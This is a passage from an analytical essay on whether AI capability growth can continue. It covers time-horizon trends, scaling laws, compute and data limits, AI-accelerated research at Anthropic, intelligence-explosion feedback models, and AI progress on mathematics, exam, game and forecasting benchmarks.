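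WeirdML, the set of machine-learning problems on which Epoch found no acceleration, did not change in the same way. But it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to rule out an acceleration. Epoch also offers a different explanation, that progress really did speed up, but mainly in programming and mathematics, where developers had concentrated their training. It is hard to tell from the evidence which explanation is right. Either way, the speed-up is a poor guide to other kinds of tasks.

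A high score on the index also does not show how useful a model is at a particular job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two that top Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch sets for an employee.

### What premise 1 can mean

The evidence supports a narrow version of premise 1. The length of the tidy, automatically scored software tasks that frontier models complete with a 50% success rate has grown exponentially since 2019. It doubled about every seven months over the first six years and has probably doubled every three to five months since 2024. The broader claim that people usually want to make, that capability itself grows exponentially, has no agreed meaning until someone finds a unit for capability.

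Even the narrow version leaves a gap in the extrapolation argument, because the scale doesn't show where the best human experts would fall. When METR applied its method to the people who attempted its tasks, their time horizon was about an hour and a half, meaning that they completed about half the tasks of that length. GPT-5 exceeded that in August 2025. This doesn't show that it had become a superhuman programmer, since the people it was compared with were contractors working on unfamiliar projects.

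A model passes or fails each task, so its time horizon doesn't show whether it did the task better than a person would, as the best programmers might by finishing a 16-hour task in four hours or finding a solution that runs ten times faster than anyone else's. In the formula for catching up, d × log₂(H/M), METR can provide the doubling time d and the models' level M, at least for software, but not H, the level of the best experts. The 2,000 hours used earlier are a year of someone's work, which is a long task but doesn't necessarily require superhuman ability.

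To apply the argument to a specific weakness, such as scheduling nurses' shifts, someone would have to collect data on that task. They could give several generations of models and experienced human planners the same staff lists and rules, then compare the schedules for cost and fairness. The results would show how quickly the models were improving and how far they still were from the best planner.

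## What drives the growth and how long it can last

METR's chart shows how fast time horizons have grown, but whether the growth will last (premise 2) depends on what causes it. Most of the known causes are things developers buy. The main one is compute, the number of calculations used to train a model. Developers can't keep multiplying it every year forever, as they have so far.

### What more compute buys

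A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's prediction error to the compute, data or size used in training. The error measures how badly the model predicts the next token of text it has not seen before. For compute, the law has a simple form:

reducible error ∝ C^(−α)

The reducible error, which is the part a better model could remove, is proportional to C^(−α), where C is compute and α is a small positive number. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) estimated α at about 0.05 in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. At that value, ten times the compute multiplies the error by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, a cut of about 11%. Cutting the remaining error by another 11% takes another tenfold increase in compute. Halving the error would take 2²⁰, or about a million, times the compute.

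Steady gains therefore need exponentially growing inputs. A developer that adds the same number of chips every year gets a smaller improvement from each addition, but one that multiplies its compute by ten every 18 months cuts the error by the same percentage each time.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) later revised the law in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, finding that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. Their model Chinchilla was a quarter of the size of the earlier Gopher but trained on more than four times as much text, and it performed better with about the same compute. They concluded that model size and data should grow in equal proportion, so 100 times the compute calls for ten times the text.

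They also included a floor, the error that no model can remove because nobody can predict exactly what a person will write next. For the error above this floor, their formula implies an α of about 0.15, so ten times the compute removes about 30% of it. The 11% from the 2020 formula is not directly comparable, because that formula treated all error as reducible. If the total error is 2.0 and the floor is 1.7, removing 30% of the remaining 0.3 lowers the total by less than 5%.

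### Small cuts in error, large jumps in ability

A small fall in average error can still bring a large gain on a particular task. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in several sizes on the same amount of text. The version with 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) got less than 10% of three-digit additions right, while the full version, with 175 billion, got 80.2% right. Training the full version took about 13 times as much compute, which by the 2020 formula should lower the average error by only about 12%.

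Performance can seem to jump suddenly partly because an exact-match test gives no credit for getting most of the digits right. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, showed that many sudden jumps turn into smooth improvement when the scoring gives partial credit. But the smooth curve doesn't help someone who needs a fully correct answer.

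The average error also barely reflects gains in rare skills. Suppose that one token in 100,000 is the answer to a sum, and that learning to add lowers the error on those tokens by 5 units. The average error falls by only 0.00005, too little to notice on a chart. So even if a scaling law holds, we can't use it to predict when a model will learn to schedule nurses' shifts. It supports a forecast of general progress much better than a forecast about one weak task.

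### Four sources of growth

Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train the largest models has grown four to five times a year since about 2010. By its figures, training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations in 2023 and training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ in 2025, close to fourfold growth a year. Few firm figures exist for 2026 because companies no longer publish them. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Claude Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggests that it was about five times larger.

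Better algorithms let developers get more from each calculation. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) combines increased compute and better algorithms in one measure, effective compute. It is the factor by which developers would have had to increase compute to match the newer model with the older algorithms. Using twice the compute with algorithms that need half as much counts as a fourfold increase.

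Compute grows fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency grows 2.8-fold, so effective compute grows about elevenfold a year. Compute contributes slightly more than half of that growth on a logarithmic scale. But algorithmic gains depend partly on compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that most of the measured efficiency gains came from innovations that help large models far more than small ones. If compute stopped growing, algorithmic progress would probably slow too.

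For a while, reinforcement learning grew much faster than either. OpenAI used about ten times as much training compute for o3 as for o1, which came out only months earlier. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that progress on its general index became 90% faster starting in April 2024, an acceleration that came with reasoning models. In 2025 Epoch AI warned that compute for reinforcement learning could keep growing tenfold every few months for perhaps another year, after which its growth would have to slow to that of total compute. xAI said that Grok 4 already used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for learning from text. By 2026, therefore, xAI at least had little room left to get a further one-time boost from shifting compute to reinforcement learning.

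The last source of growth is the compute models use while answering. In 2025 Epoch AI found that reasoning models' answers to benchmark questions were growing about five times longer each year. Developers can also run many copies of a model at once. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, took about 10,000 agents 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). That is about 100 years of continuous work by a single agent.

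This can raise performance very quickly, but the developer has to pay for it again with each new problem. A hospital won't run 10,000 agents to improve its staff rota. But Epoch AI found in 2025 that the price of reaching a fixed score had been falling by a factor of between nine and 900 a year, depending on the benchmark, so a very expensive result can become affordable within a year or two.

### When the inputs run short

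*Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, Epoch AI, 2024) estimates the largest training run that each of four constraints would allow by 2030. The estimates have wide ranges.

| Constraint | Largest possible run, in calculations |
|---|---|
| Electric power | 2 × 10²⁹ |
| Chip production | 9 × 10²⁹ |
| Training data | 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Delays as data moves between chips | 3 × 10³¹ |

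Electric power is the tightest limit. It allows a training run 400 times larger than Grok 4's, which developers would reach in late 2029 at fourfold annual growth. On these estimates the trend can just about continue until the end of the decade, but the study gives no reason to expect the same pace after that.

Epoch AI and EPRI, an American electricity research institute, estimated in 2025 that the largest training run would draw between 4 and 16 gigawatts by 2030. A large nuclear reactor produces about one gigawatt. The International Energy Agency projected in November 2026 that data centres would use 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, about twice the 2025 figure, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*. AI facilities account for about three quarters of the increase, or roughly 44 gigawatts of continuous power. That could supply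 between three and eleven of the largest runs if none of it were used to answer users' questions.

The world can generate that much electricity, but getting it to the right places is harder. The agency cites shortages of power equipment and delays in connecting data centres to the grid. It says planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the local grids can now support, and that companies won't build all of them. These delays are already happening, so they could slow growth well before 2030.

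The agency also lists shortages of memory and of chip packaging, the step that joins processors and memory into one unit. AI orders and supply agreements take about half of available memory capacity, according to the market researcher IDC, cited in Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027*. Even if AI companies outbid every phone and computer maker, they could only about double their share. After that, they would have to wait for new factories or use less memory per calculation.

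Todd reports that the price of renting computing power used to fall by about 30% a year but rose by 30% in four months in early 2026. The increase probably reflects both scarcity and how useful AI has become.

Data may run short sooner than power. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated that people have written about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text and that developers would exhaust it between 2026 and 2032. Alibaba trained its 2025 model Qwen3 on about 36 trillion tokens. If compute grows fourfold a year and data grows in proportion to model size, the text needed doubles every year, and a model would require all 300 trillion tokens by 2028. Developers can reuse text several times, have models write more of it, or rely more on reinforcement learning, which needs problems for models to practise on. These substitutes work best where a computer can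 check the result, so a shortage of text could make progress more uneven without stopping it.

A lack of money is unlikely to stop growth in the next two years, because revenue has grown faster than training costs. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that the cost of the most expensive training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year and would pass $1 billion by 2027. By Todd's figures, the combined revenue of frontier companies (leaving out Google's Gemini) grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026.

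Revenue can't keep growing 4.7-fold a year for five years. If it started at $100 billion a year, it would end above $200 trillion, well over the world's annual output. Investors can pay for data centres ahead of revenue, but only while they believe the revenue will come.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate how a slowdown in spending would affect time horizons. In their model, time horizons grow in proportion to the growth rate of compute, because compute also pays for the experiments that improve algorithms. If compute grows only as fast as OpenAI's projections imply, language models reach a one-month time horizon at 80% success seven years later than the trend suggests. But the model assumes that AI won't speed up its own development enough to make up for slower growth in compute.

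### METR's investigation of Anthropic

The best evidence on whether this assumption is wrong comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, described in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

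The estimate of roughly twofold progress on well-specified tasks relies partly on AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch's index. Scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the same data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests the difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

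The result depends heavily on unreleased models. Mowshowitz points out that the public models alone can be read as showing a single jump at Mythos, with the same pace of growth before and after. That reading is hard to sustain once internal models are included, but there could still have been both a jump and faster growth. The forum user dprkay (2026) replotted the data in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before also fits quite well. If the jump came from making the model much larger, only the 1.63-fold increase in pace would be relevant to future growth.

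METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It also reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

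Outsiders cannot verify the 80% figure because Anthropic, which had the right to remove any non-public information, removed key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details about bottlenecks and forecasts. It told METR that it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers go faster. Bot Mutiny adds that one member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

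Anthropic's statements became less cautious over the same period. In its public August risk report, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below twofold and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the company's July models had plausibly already crossed its early warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, but it based this on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had seen so far.

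### How much faster are the researchers?

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up Anthropic's researchers by much more than two times. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gives the reasoning, which works roughly as follows:

1. Progress comes from training compute and from better algorithms. If each contributes half and only the algorithms speed up, they have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.
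2. Better algorithms need both researchers' work and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, making researchers nine times faster makes algorithms improve only √9, or three, times as fast. A speed-up of two to three times in algorithms therefore requires researchers to be four to nine times faster.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more work. Cotra's best guess for the speed-up needed today is about ten times.

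Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which Cotra finds surprisingly close. But self-reports are weak evidence. Todd cites a METR study in which software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI helped them. In the spring, when Anthropic's staff reported a speed-up of about four times, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated that the true figure was about 1.6, enough to speed up progress by about 20%. A rise from 1.6 to ten in about half a year would be extraordinary, so at least one of those two estimates is probably far off.

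Cotra's calculation is also sensitive to METR's headline figure. With METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers, algorithms would need to improve 1.8 times as fast and researchers would need to be only about 3.2 times faster, before allowing for easy ideas running out. That would still be a large effect from a technology that made little difference to AI research two years earlier.

### Can the loop sustain itself?

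AI that speeds up research leads to better AI, which speeds up research again. Many people call this recursive self-improvement, although they disagree about how strong the effect must be to count. In a July research note, two METR researchers avoid the term and ask how strong the feedback is (METR, 2026).

A simple model shows why the strength matters so much. Suppose ordinary research improves AI by one unit, and the better AI then helps researchers find a further r units. Those lead to another r² units, and so on. If r is below 1, the total is 1/(1 − r):

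| Feedback, r | Total improvement from one unit |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.2 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 5 |
| 1 or more | no limit |

Naam (2026) argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would need to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. In this simple model, that puts r between 0.1 and 0.2, so AI would add about 11% to 25% to ordinary progress. Naam still expects very rapid progress compared with almost any other technology, and he says he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

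His case relies partly on OpenAI's data, which show agents completing only short pieces of research work, and partly on diminishing returns. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) summarises the second point: each advance requires more compute and money than the last, and each gain in AI's ability speeds up research by less. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. They accept that progress has accelerated but find that each unit of it has cost more and that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

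Naam also argued in September that there was no sign of runaway acceleration. METR's assessment, published six weeks later, weakens this part of his case the most. If AI supplies 80% of a doubling, it has raised the pace to about 1.8 times the baseline. If that pace lasts, the simple model gives an r of about 0.44, which is more than twice the top of Naam's range but less than half of what a self-sustaining loop needs.

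The pace might not last, though. Giving every researcher a much better AI assistant speeds up work immediately, but progress slows again once the easiest ideas are gone, unless the assistants keep improving fast enough. One year of data isn't enough to distinguish a temporary gain from a strong feedback loop.

A lack of compute for experiments could also weaken the loop. Even many capable automated researchers would achieve little if each had to wait a month for chips to test an idea. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) shows that an explosion can happen only if researchers' work substitutes well enough for experiments and ideas don't become harder to find too quickly. The paper's baseline estimate, based on data from leading AI companies, suggests that work can replace compute fairly well. But the estimate that accounts for the growing size of the most important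 experiments suggests that work can't replace compute.

The time it takes to develop each generation of AI also limits growth. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that growth can't become infinite by a finite date unless the time needed for each round of AI improving AI rapidly approaches zero. If each new generation takes at least three months to train and put to use, there can be at most four generations a year, however capable they are. This rules out only the most extreme scenario, since progress could still be faster than exponential.

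The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel answers the sceptics most directly. In the essay that Smith quotes, he argues that AI research resembles mathematics, where models went from failing at four-digit sums to solving a famous open problem in about three years. In both fields, a computer can check results, and it helps to be persistent and able to combine ideas from different areas. He also argues that once models match the best human researchers, their speed alone would make progress much faster. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) says he expects superintelligence by 2030.

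The comparison with mathematics is only partly convincing. A computer can check a proof in minutes, but testing a training method for a large model may take weeks on thousands of chips. Models also did poorly in Epoch AI's October test of invention, even though they could measure how well each idea worked. Patel himself has long argued that models are less productive because they can't learn on the job, so he doesn't think today's systems are already good enough.

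The July note falls between the two camps. It lists reasons why an acceleration might fizzle out, including shortages of data and compute, but finds overwhelming evidence for none of them. It concludes that nobody can rule out a long and rapid acceleration. METR's later assessment found no clear bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding. METR's researchers had expected less as recently as April, when they told The Star (*How do you measure an AI boom?*, 2026) that the chance of an intelligence explosion starting in 2026 was between less than 1% and about 10%.

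### Premise 2 over two years and over five

Steady exponential growth is enough for the extrapolation argument, which doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion. The feedback loop only has to offset any slowdown in compute growth. If compute provides half of progress and its growth rate falls by half, algorithms have to improve 1.5 times as fast to maintain the overall pace. If compute stops growing, they have to improve twice as fast. Cotra estimates that Anthropic's algorithms are already improving that fast, but the company's compute for experiments is still growing.

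Premise 2 is likely to hold until late 2028, at least at the older pace, with time horizons doubling every seven months. A probability of about 80% seems reasonable. Epoch's estimates suggest that compute can keep growing until then, revenue has been growing faster than training costs, and AI is already speeding up some of the research. Grid connections and memory could slow the growth of compute, but time horizons have recently been doubling about twice as fast as the older pace, so their growth could slow by about half and still match it. A financial crash, strict regulation or a conflict over Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, could still end the trend early.

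The chance that the trend continues for five years is closer to even. By late 2031, fourfold annual growth would require training runs about 1,000 times larger than today's, beyond the power limit that Epoch estimated for 2030. Compute will probably be growing more slowly by then, so the outcome depends on whether AI-assisted research can make up for the slowdown. The formula that uses only the trend's age gives a 58% chance of five more years. The known limits on compute justify a lower estimate, though not a much lower one given METR's findings.

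This difference matters most for the tasks that models do worst. Going from a 40-hour time horizon, roughly where the best models are on software tasks, to a 2,000-hour working year takes 5.6 doublings, or 20 months at 3.6 months each. Reaching 2,000 hours on tasks where the time horizon is 100 times shorter takes 12.3 doublings. Even if models improve as fast on those tasks as on software, that takes 3.7 years at the current pace, or 5.4 years if the pace halves after two years.

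## Failures that have since been overcome

In October 2021, Cobbe and colleagues showed that even the largest language models struggled with grade-school word problems. In November 2026, a mathematician working with unreleased versions of Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics. In about five years, models had progressed through the whole range of human mathematical ability, from that of schoolchildren to that of the best researchers. Mathematics is therefore a good test of premise 4, that human performance is a finite point on the scale and higher performance is possible.

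### School problems and olympiad problems

In March 2023, 17 months after the school problems were released, OpenAI's GPT-4 solved 92% of them. As with two-digit addition, a careful adult can get nearly all of them right, so a model can score only slightly higher.

djbinder (2026) recalls in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that only a few years ago people mocked frontier models because they couldn't multiply consistently. That weakness was a poor guide to how they would do at harder mathematics. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the main world contest for school students.

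djbinder describes this as matching the world's best high schoolers, which is slightly generous. Both models solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold, while a few students solved all six. The models were expert at olympiad problems by then but not superhuman, a little under four years after Cobbe and colleagues published their results.

### FrontierMath

Epoch AI released a much harder test, FrontierMath, in November 2024. A typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant branch of mathematics several hours, and the hardest take days, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. The model submits a short program that returns its answer, often a whole number, and a computer checks that answer without anyone reading the model's argument.

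The best models solved about 2% of the problems at launch. In December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Thinking set a record by solving 40.3% (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI launches GPT-5.2 with cutting-edge math capabilities*, 2025). By September 2026, the best score was 94% (Todd, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, 2026). The best score rose 38 percentage points in the first 13 months and 54 points in the next nine, so progress seems to have doubled in speed.

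Most of this apparent leap comes from the percentage scale. In log-odds, using natural logarithms, the three scores are −3.9, −0.4 and +2.8. They rose by 0.27 a month in the first period and 0.35 a month in the second, only about 30% faster.

Steady growth in log-odds is easy to overlook at first. At 0.3 a month, a model takes ten months to go from 0.1% to 2%, a rise that hardly shows on an ordinary chart. It reaches 50% after another 13 months and 98% after 13 more. Todd admits that he hadn't fully appreciated this, and notes that a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. In log-odds, the steps are 0.7 and 0.8.

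However, the scores of 2% and 40% are from the first version of the test, and the score of 94% is from the second. Epoch AI released the second version in June 2026 because it had found errors in 42% of the problems. It corrected 135 problems and removed 12.

Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on the first version of the benchmark. The same model scores 82.5% on the corrected version. The correction alone therefore raised its score by about 1.6 in log-odds, half of the apparent rise since December 2025. The old test was also closer to saturation than it looked, because a model that solved every sound problem but got no credit for the faulty ones would have scored only 58%.

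The table gives estimates of what the older scores would have been on the second version, assuming that the correction multiplied every model's score by 1.65, as it did GPT-5.4 Pro's.

| Date | Reported score | Log-odds | Estimated score on version 2 | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 2% | −3.9 | 3% | −3.4 |
| December 2025 | 40% | −0.4 | 66% | +0.7 |
| September 2026 | 94% | +2.8 | 94% | +2.8 |

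On comparable scores, the rise was probably from about 66% to 94%, rather than from 40%. The log-odds rose by about 0.31 a month before December 2025 and 0.23 a month afterward. I wouldn't read much into that slowdown, because a few remaining faulty problems would hold down any score near the top.

 That slowdown would also be a weak basis for a forecast, since it rests on three scores and one conversion factor.

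OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has seen most of the problems, but the results don't suggest that this gave its models an unfair advantage. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the main problems whose solutions OpenAI has and 42% of those whose solutions Epoch AI withholds, a difference that is not statistically significant. On the hardest problems, Tier 4, GPT-5.2 Pro solved 18% of those OpenAI has and 50% of the rest, according to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*. The newer GPT-6 Astra scores 98% on the corrected version of Tier 4, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* calls that test saturated.

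The date when models passed people is less clear. In a 2025 competition that Epoch AI ran, teams of mathematicians and strong students had four and a half hours to work on a selection of the problems. The average team solved about 19%, and all the teams together solved about 35%. OpenAI's o4-mini solved about 22%, so within months of the test's launch, models were already at the level of an expert team with limited time. Probably no single mathematician could now score 94% across every branch in the test. But each problem's author already knows the answer, so even a perfect score can't show that a model is better than the best specialist in each field.

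### Problems nobody had solved

Open problems don't have this limit. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* lists several that AI resolved in 2026. In May, OpenAI announced that AI had disproved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In July, the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, found using Claude Fable 5.

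On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of the problems were fully solved and special cases were settled for another 27%. OpenAI soon withdrew three proofs and repaired 14. Of the results, 42% came with complete proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Only 21% were counterexamples, so the model did much more than search for cases that break a rule.

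One of the papers proved a partial result toward the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis is about the points where the zeta function equals zero, which determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. Mathematicians knew that all the zeros in question lie in a vertical strip, and the hypothesis puts them all on its centre line. Before October, nobody could rule out more than a sliver at each edge, which narrows farther along the strip. The new proof ruled out an eighth of the strip on each side. Tim Santens, a mathematician quoted in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), had thought such a result "complete science fiction". About six weeks later, Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, proved the full hypothesis with internal Claude models.

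djbinder counted how unusual this period was. Of the 100 open problems that mathematical papers mention most, 32 fell in about six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a single year was four. People with heavy AI assistance solved some of the 32, so the count doesn't measure what models can do alone. Even so, it is strong evidence that frontier models have become superhuman at finding proofs and counterexamples for clearly stated open problems. They got there between ten and 16 months after winning olympiad gold, depending on whether one counts from the unit distance result or the Riemann hypothesis.

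### Superhuman but unreliable

A list of solved problems doesn't show how often models fail. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that "successes are announced and failures are not". To measure a success rate, they chose 68 difficult problems from a collection associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all still open in August 2026. Five models each tried every problem without human help, with a budget of $300 per attempt, and had to prove their answers in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the other four solved none.

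OpenAI's October results were far more numerous, but they came from about 4,000 problems. The model produced a result on about 9% of them and fully solved about 6%. Leech and colleagues put the computing cost very roughly at $100 to $1,000 per result, similar to the budget in the Erdős test. Two successes in 68 attempts are too few to distinguish a true rate of 3% from one of 6% or 9%, so the two sources agree fairly well.

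A model that fails at more than nine out of ten open problems can still be superhuman, because people had failed at all of them, though they had put much more effort into some than others. But on budgets like these, today's best models will probably fail at any particular open problem a mathematician has in mind.

Models do much better on research problems that people have already solved. First Proof (2026), a non-profit that tests AI on research mathematics, gave five systems ten problems known to have solutions of at most 12 pages. Each system had 24 hours and no human help, and 30 experts graded the anonymous answers. The best system, ProofCouncil, which runs GPT-6 Astra many times and checks its work, solved nine problems for $1,888. Querying Astra once per problem solved seven for $36 in total. Four months earlier, the best model had solved six or seven (Howlett, 2026, *AI scores a ‘C–’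 on its hardest math test yet*).

The reviewers were less impressed by the writing. They judged that only four of Astra's ten solutions cited earlier work adequately, and a third of ProofCouncil's answers got negative average scores for exposition. So even within mathematics, a model that is better than the best people at finding proofs can still be worse than a good researcher at explaining them.

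Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knows of no direct practical use for the results yet, but he expects mathematicians to find uses for the ideas once they understand them. Some of the ideas recombine existing ones. Roman Sauer, another contributor to Proofs and Prompts, recognised one of his favourite techniques in the solutions to two very different problems, and called those solutions "deeply creative".

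### Humanity's Last Exam

Scores have also risen from a low start outside mathematics. Humanity's Last Exam tests specialist knowledge and reasoning, with questions on subjects ranging from ancient inscriptions to hummingbird anatomy. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan et al., 2025) introduced the test and reported a score of 8% for the best model. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2.

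That is a rise in log-odds from −2.4 to +1.1 in 22 months, about half the monthly rate on FrontierMath. The two scores aren't fully comparable because only the newer model could use tools, so some of the gain may come from looking things up.

Faulty questions have held scores down here too. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics*, Sous (2026) had physicists review the questions, the official solutions and the models' answers. They traced most of the answers initially marked wrong to a bad question, a wrong official solution or a grading mistake. After they repaired or removed the flawed questions, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the exam's physics section rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. This gain of 1.4 in log-odds is nearly as large as GPT-5.4 Pro's gain from the corrected FrontierMath, although the physics scores before and after cover different sets of questions because some were removed.

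These corrections partly support the extrapolation argument, because models had overcome some of their apparent failures before anyone noticed. But they also show that part of the steep rise in scores on hard tests came from fixing the tests.

Whether 74.2% is superhuman depends on the comparison. No individual could answer three quarters of questions from so many fields, so models have far more breadth than any one person. A panel with a leading specialist for every question is much harder to beat, and a test with an answer key can't show a model beating it by much, because the questions came from specialists who already knew the answers.

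### Finishing a game and playing it well

In early 2025, language models' attempts to play the 1990s children's game *Pokémon Red* became a popular example of their weaknesses. Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had won three of the game's eight badges, while viewers of a live broadcast watched it wander around the same cave for days. In May 2025, about three months after this failure became famous, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished the nearly identical *Pokémon Blue*.

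Gemini needed 813 hours for that first run and about 406 for a second, according to Google's report on the model. An ordinary player needs roughly 25 to 30 hours, and the fastest players finish in under two without exploiting programming errors. Gemini's hours include the time it spent thinking while the game waited, so they make its play look worse than it was. But it also had help from software that turned the screen into text and from tools for finding a route.

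Counting actions avoids the problem of thinking time. GPT-5 finished *Pokémon Red* in August 2025 with about 6,500 actions, roughly a third as many as o3 had needed. That is quick progress, but models in 2025 were only competent at the game, not superhuman.

The best players also leave little room for improvement. The game has fixed distances to walk and battles to win, so even perfect play takes a minimum amount of time. A superhuman model might beat the record by minutes, but it couldn't finish a hundred times faster, however many times its general ability doubled.

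### Forecasting and chance

Chance sets a different kind of limit when models forecast world events. ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, asks people and models for the probability of events that haven't happened yet, so nobody can look up the answers. It uses the Brier score, on which lower is better:

Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

The score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose that, given everything anyone could find out today, an event has a 70% chance of happening. A perfect forecaster says 70% and scores 0.09 if it happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, for an average of 0.21. Greater intelligence can't lower that average without new information. A forecaster who says 60% averages 0.22, only 0.01 worse. Telling the two forecasters apart with reasonable confidence would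 take about 340 questions like this one.

When the test began in 2024, the best models were about as good as the median member of the public. By October 2025 they had clearly passed that level but were still behind superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting events. Adjusted for the difficulty of the questions, the superforecasters' average score was 0.081, against 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5 (lower is better).

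Nobody knows how much of that 0.081 is unavoidable. A perfect model would beat the superforecasters by only about 0.01 if chance accounts for 0.07 of it, but by about 0.05 if chance accounts for 0.03. A model might also reduce the part due to chance by reading thousands of local news reports that no person has time for, and so turn some forecasts of 70% into forecasts of 90%. Premise 4 probably holds for forecasting, but the margin could be so small that only a very long test would detect it.

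### How fast models crossed the human range

The gap between a good human performer and the best one can be small compared with the progress models make in a year. In Epoch AI's FrontierMath competition, the average team's score and the combined score of all the teams differed by 0.8 in log-odds. At the pace models later improved on that test, they would gain that much in about three months.

Other abilities have taken much longer. Chess programs took 30 years to go from playing in amateur tournaments, as Mac Hack did in 1967, to beating the world champion, as Deep Blue did in 1997. Fast progress in mathematics therefore doesn't guarantee fast progress in every field, particularly since computers can check proofs and developers have trained models heavily on them.

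A list of overcome failures, like Erdil's list of new skills, leaves out the failures that remain, so it makes the usual wait for a failure to be overcome look too short. Suppose critics publicised ten failures in 2021. Models overcame five of them after one, one, two, three and three years, and the other five remain in 2026. The average wait is two years for the five that were overcome, but for all ten it is at least three and a half years and could be far longer.

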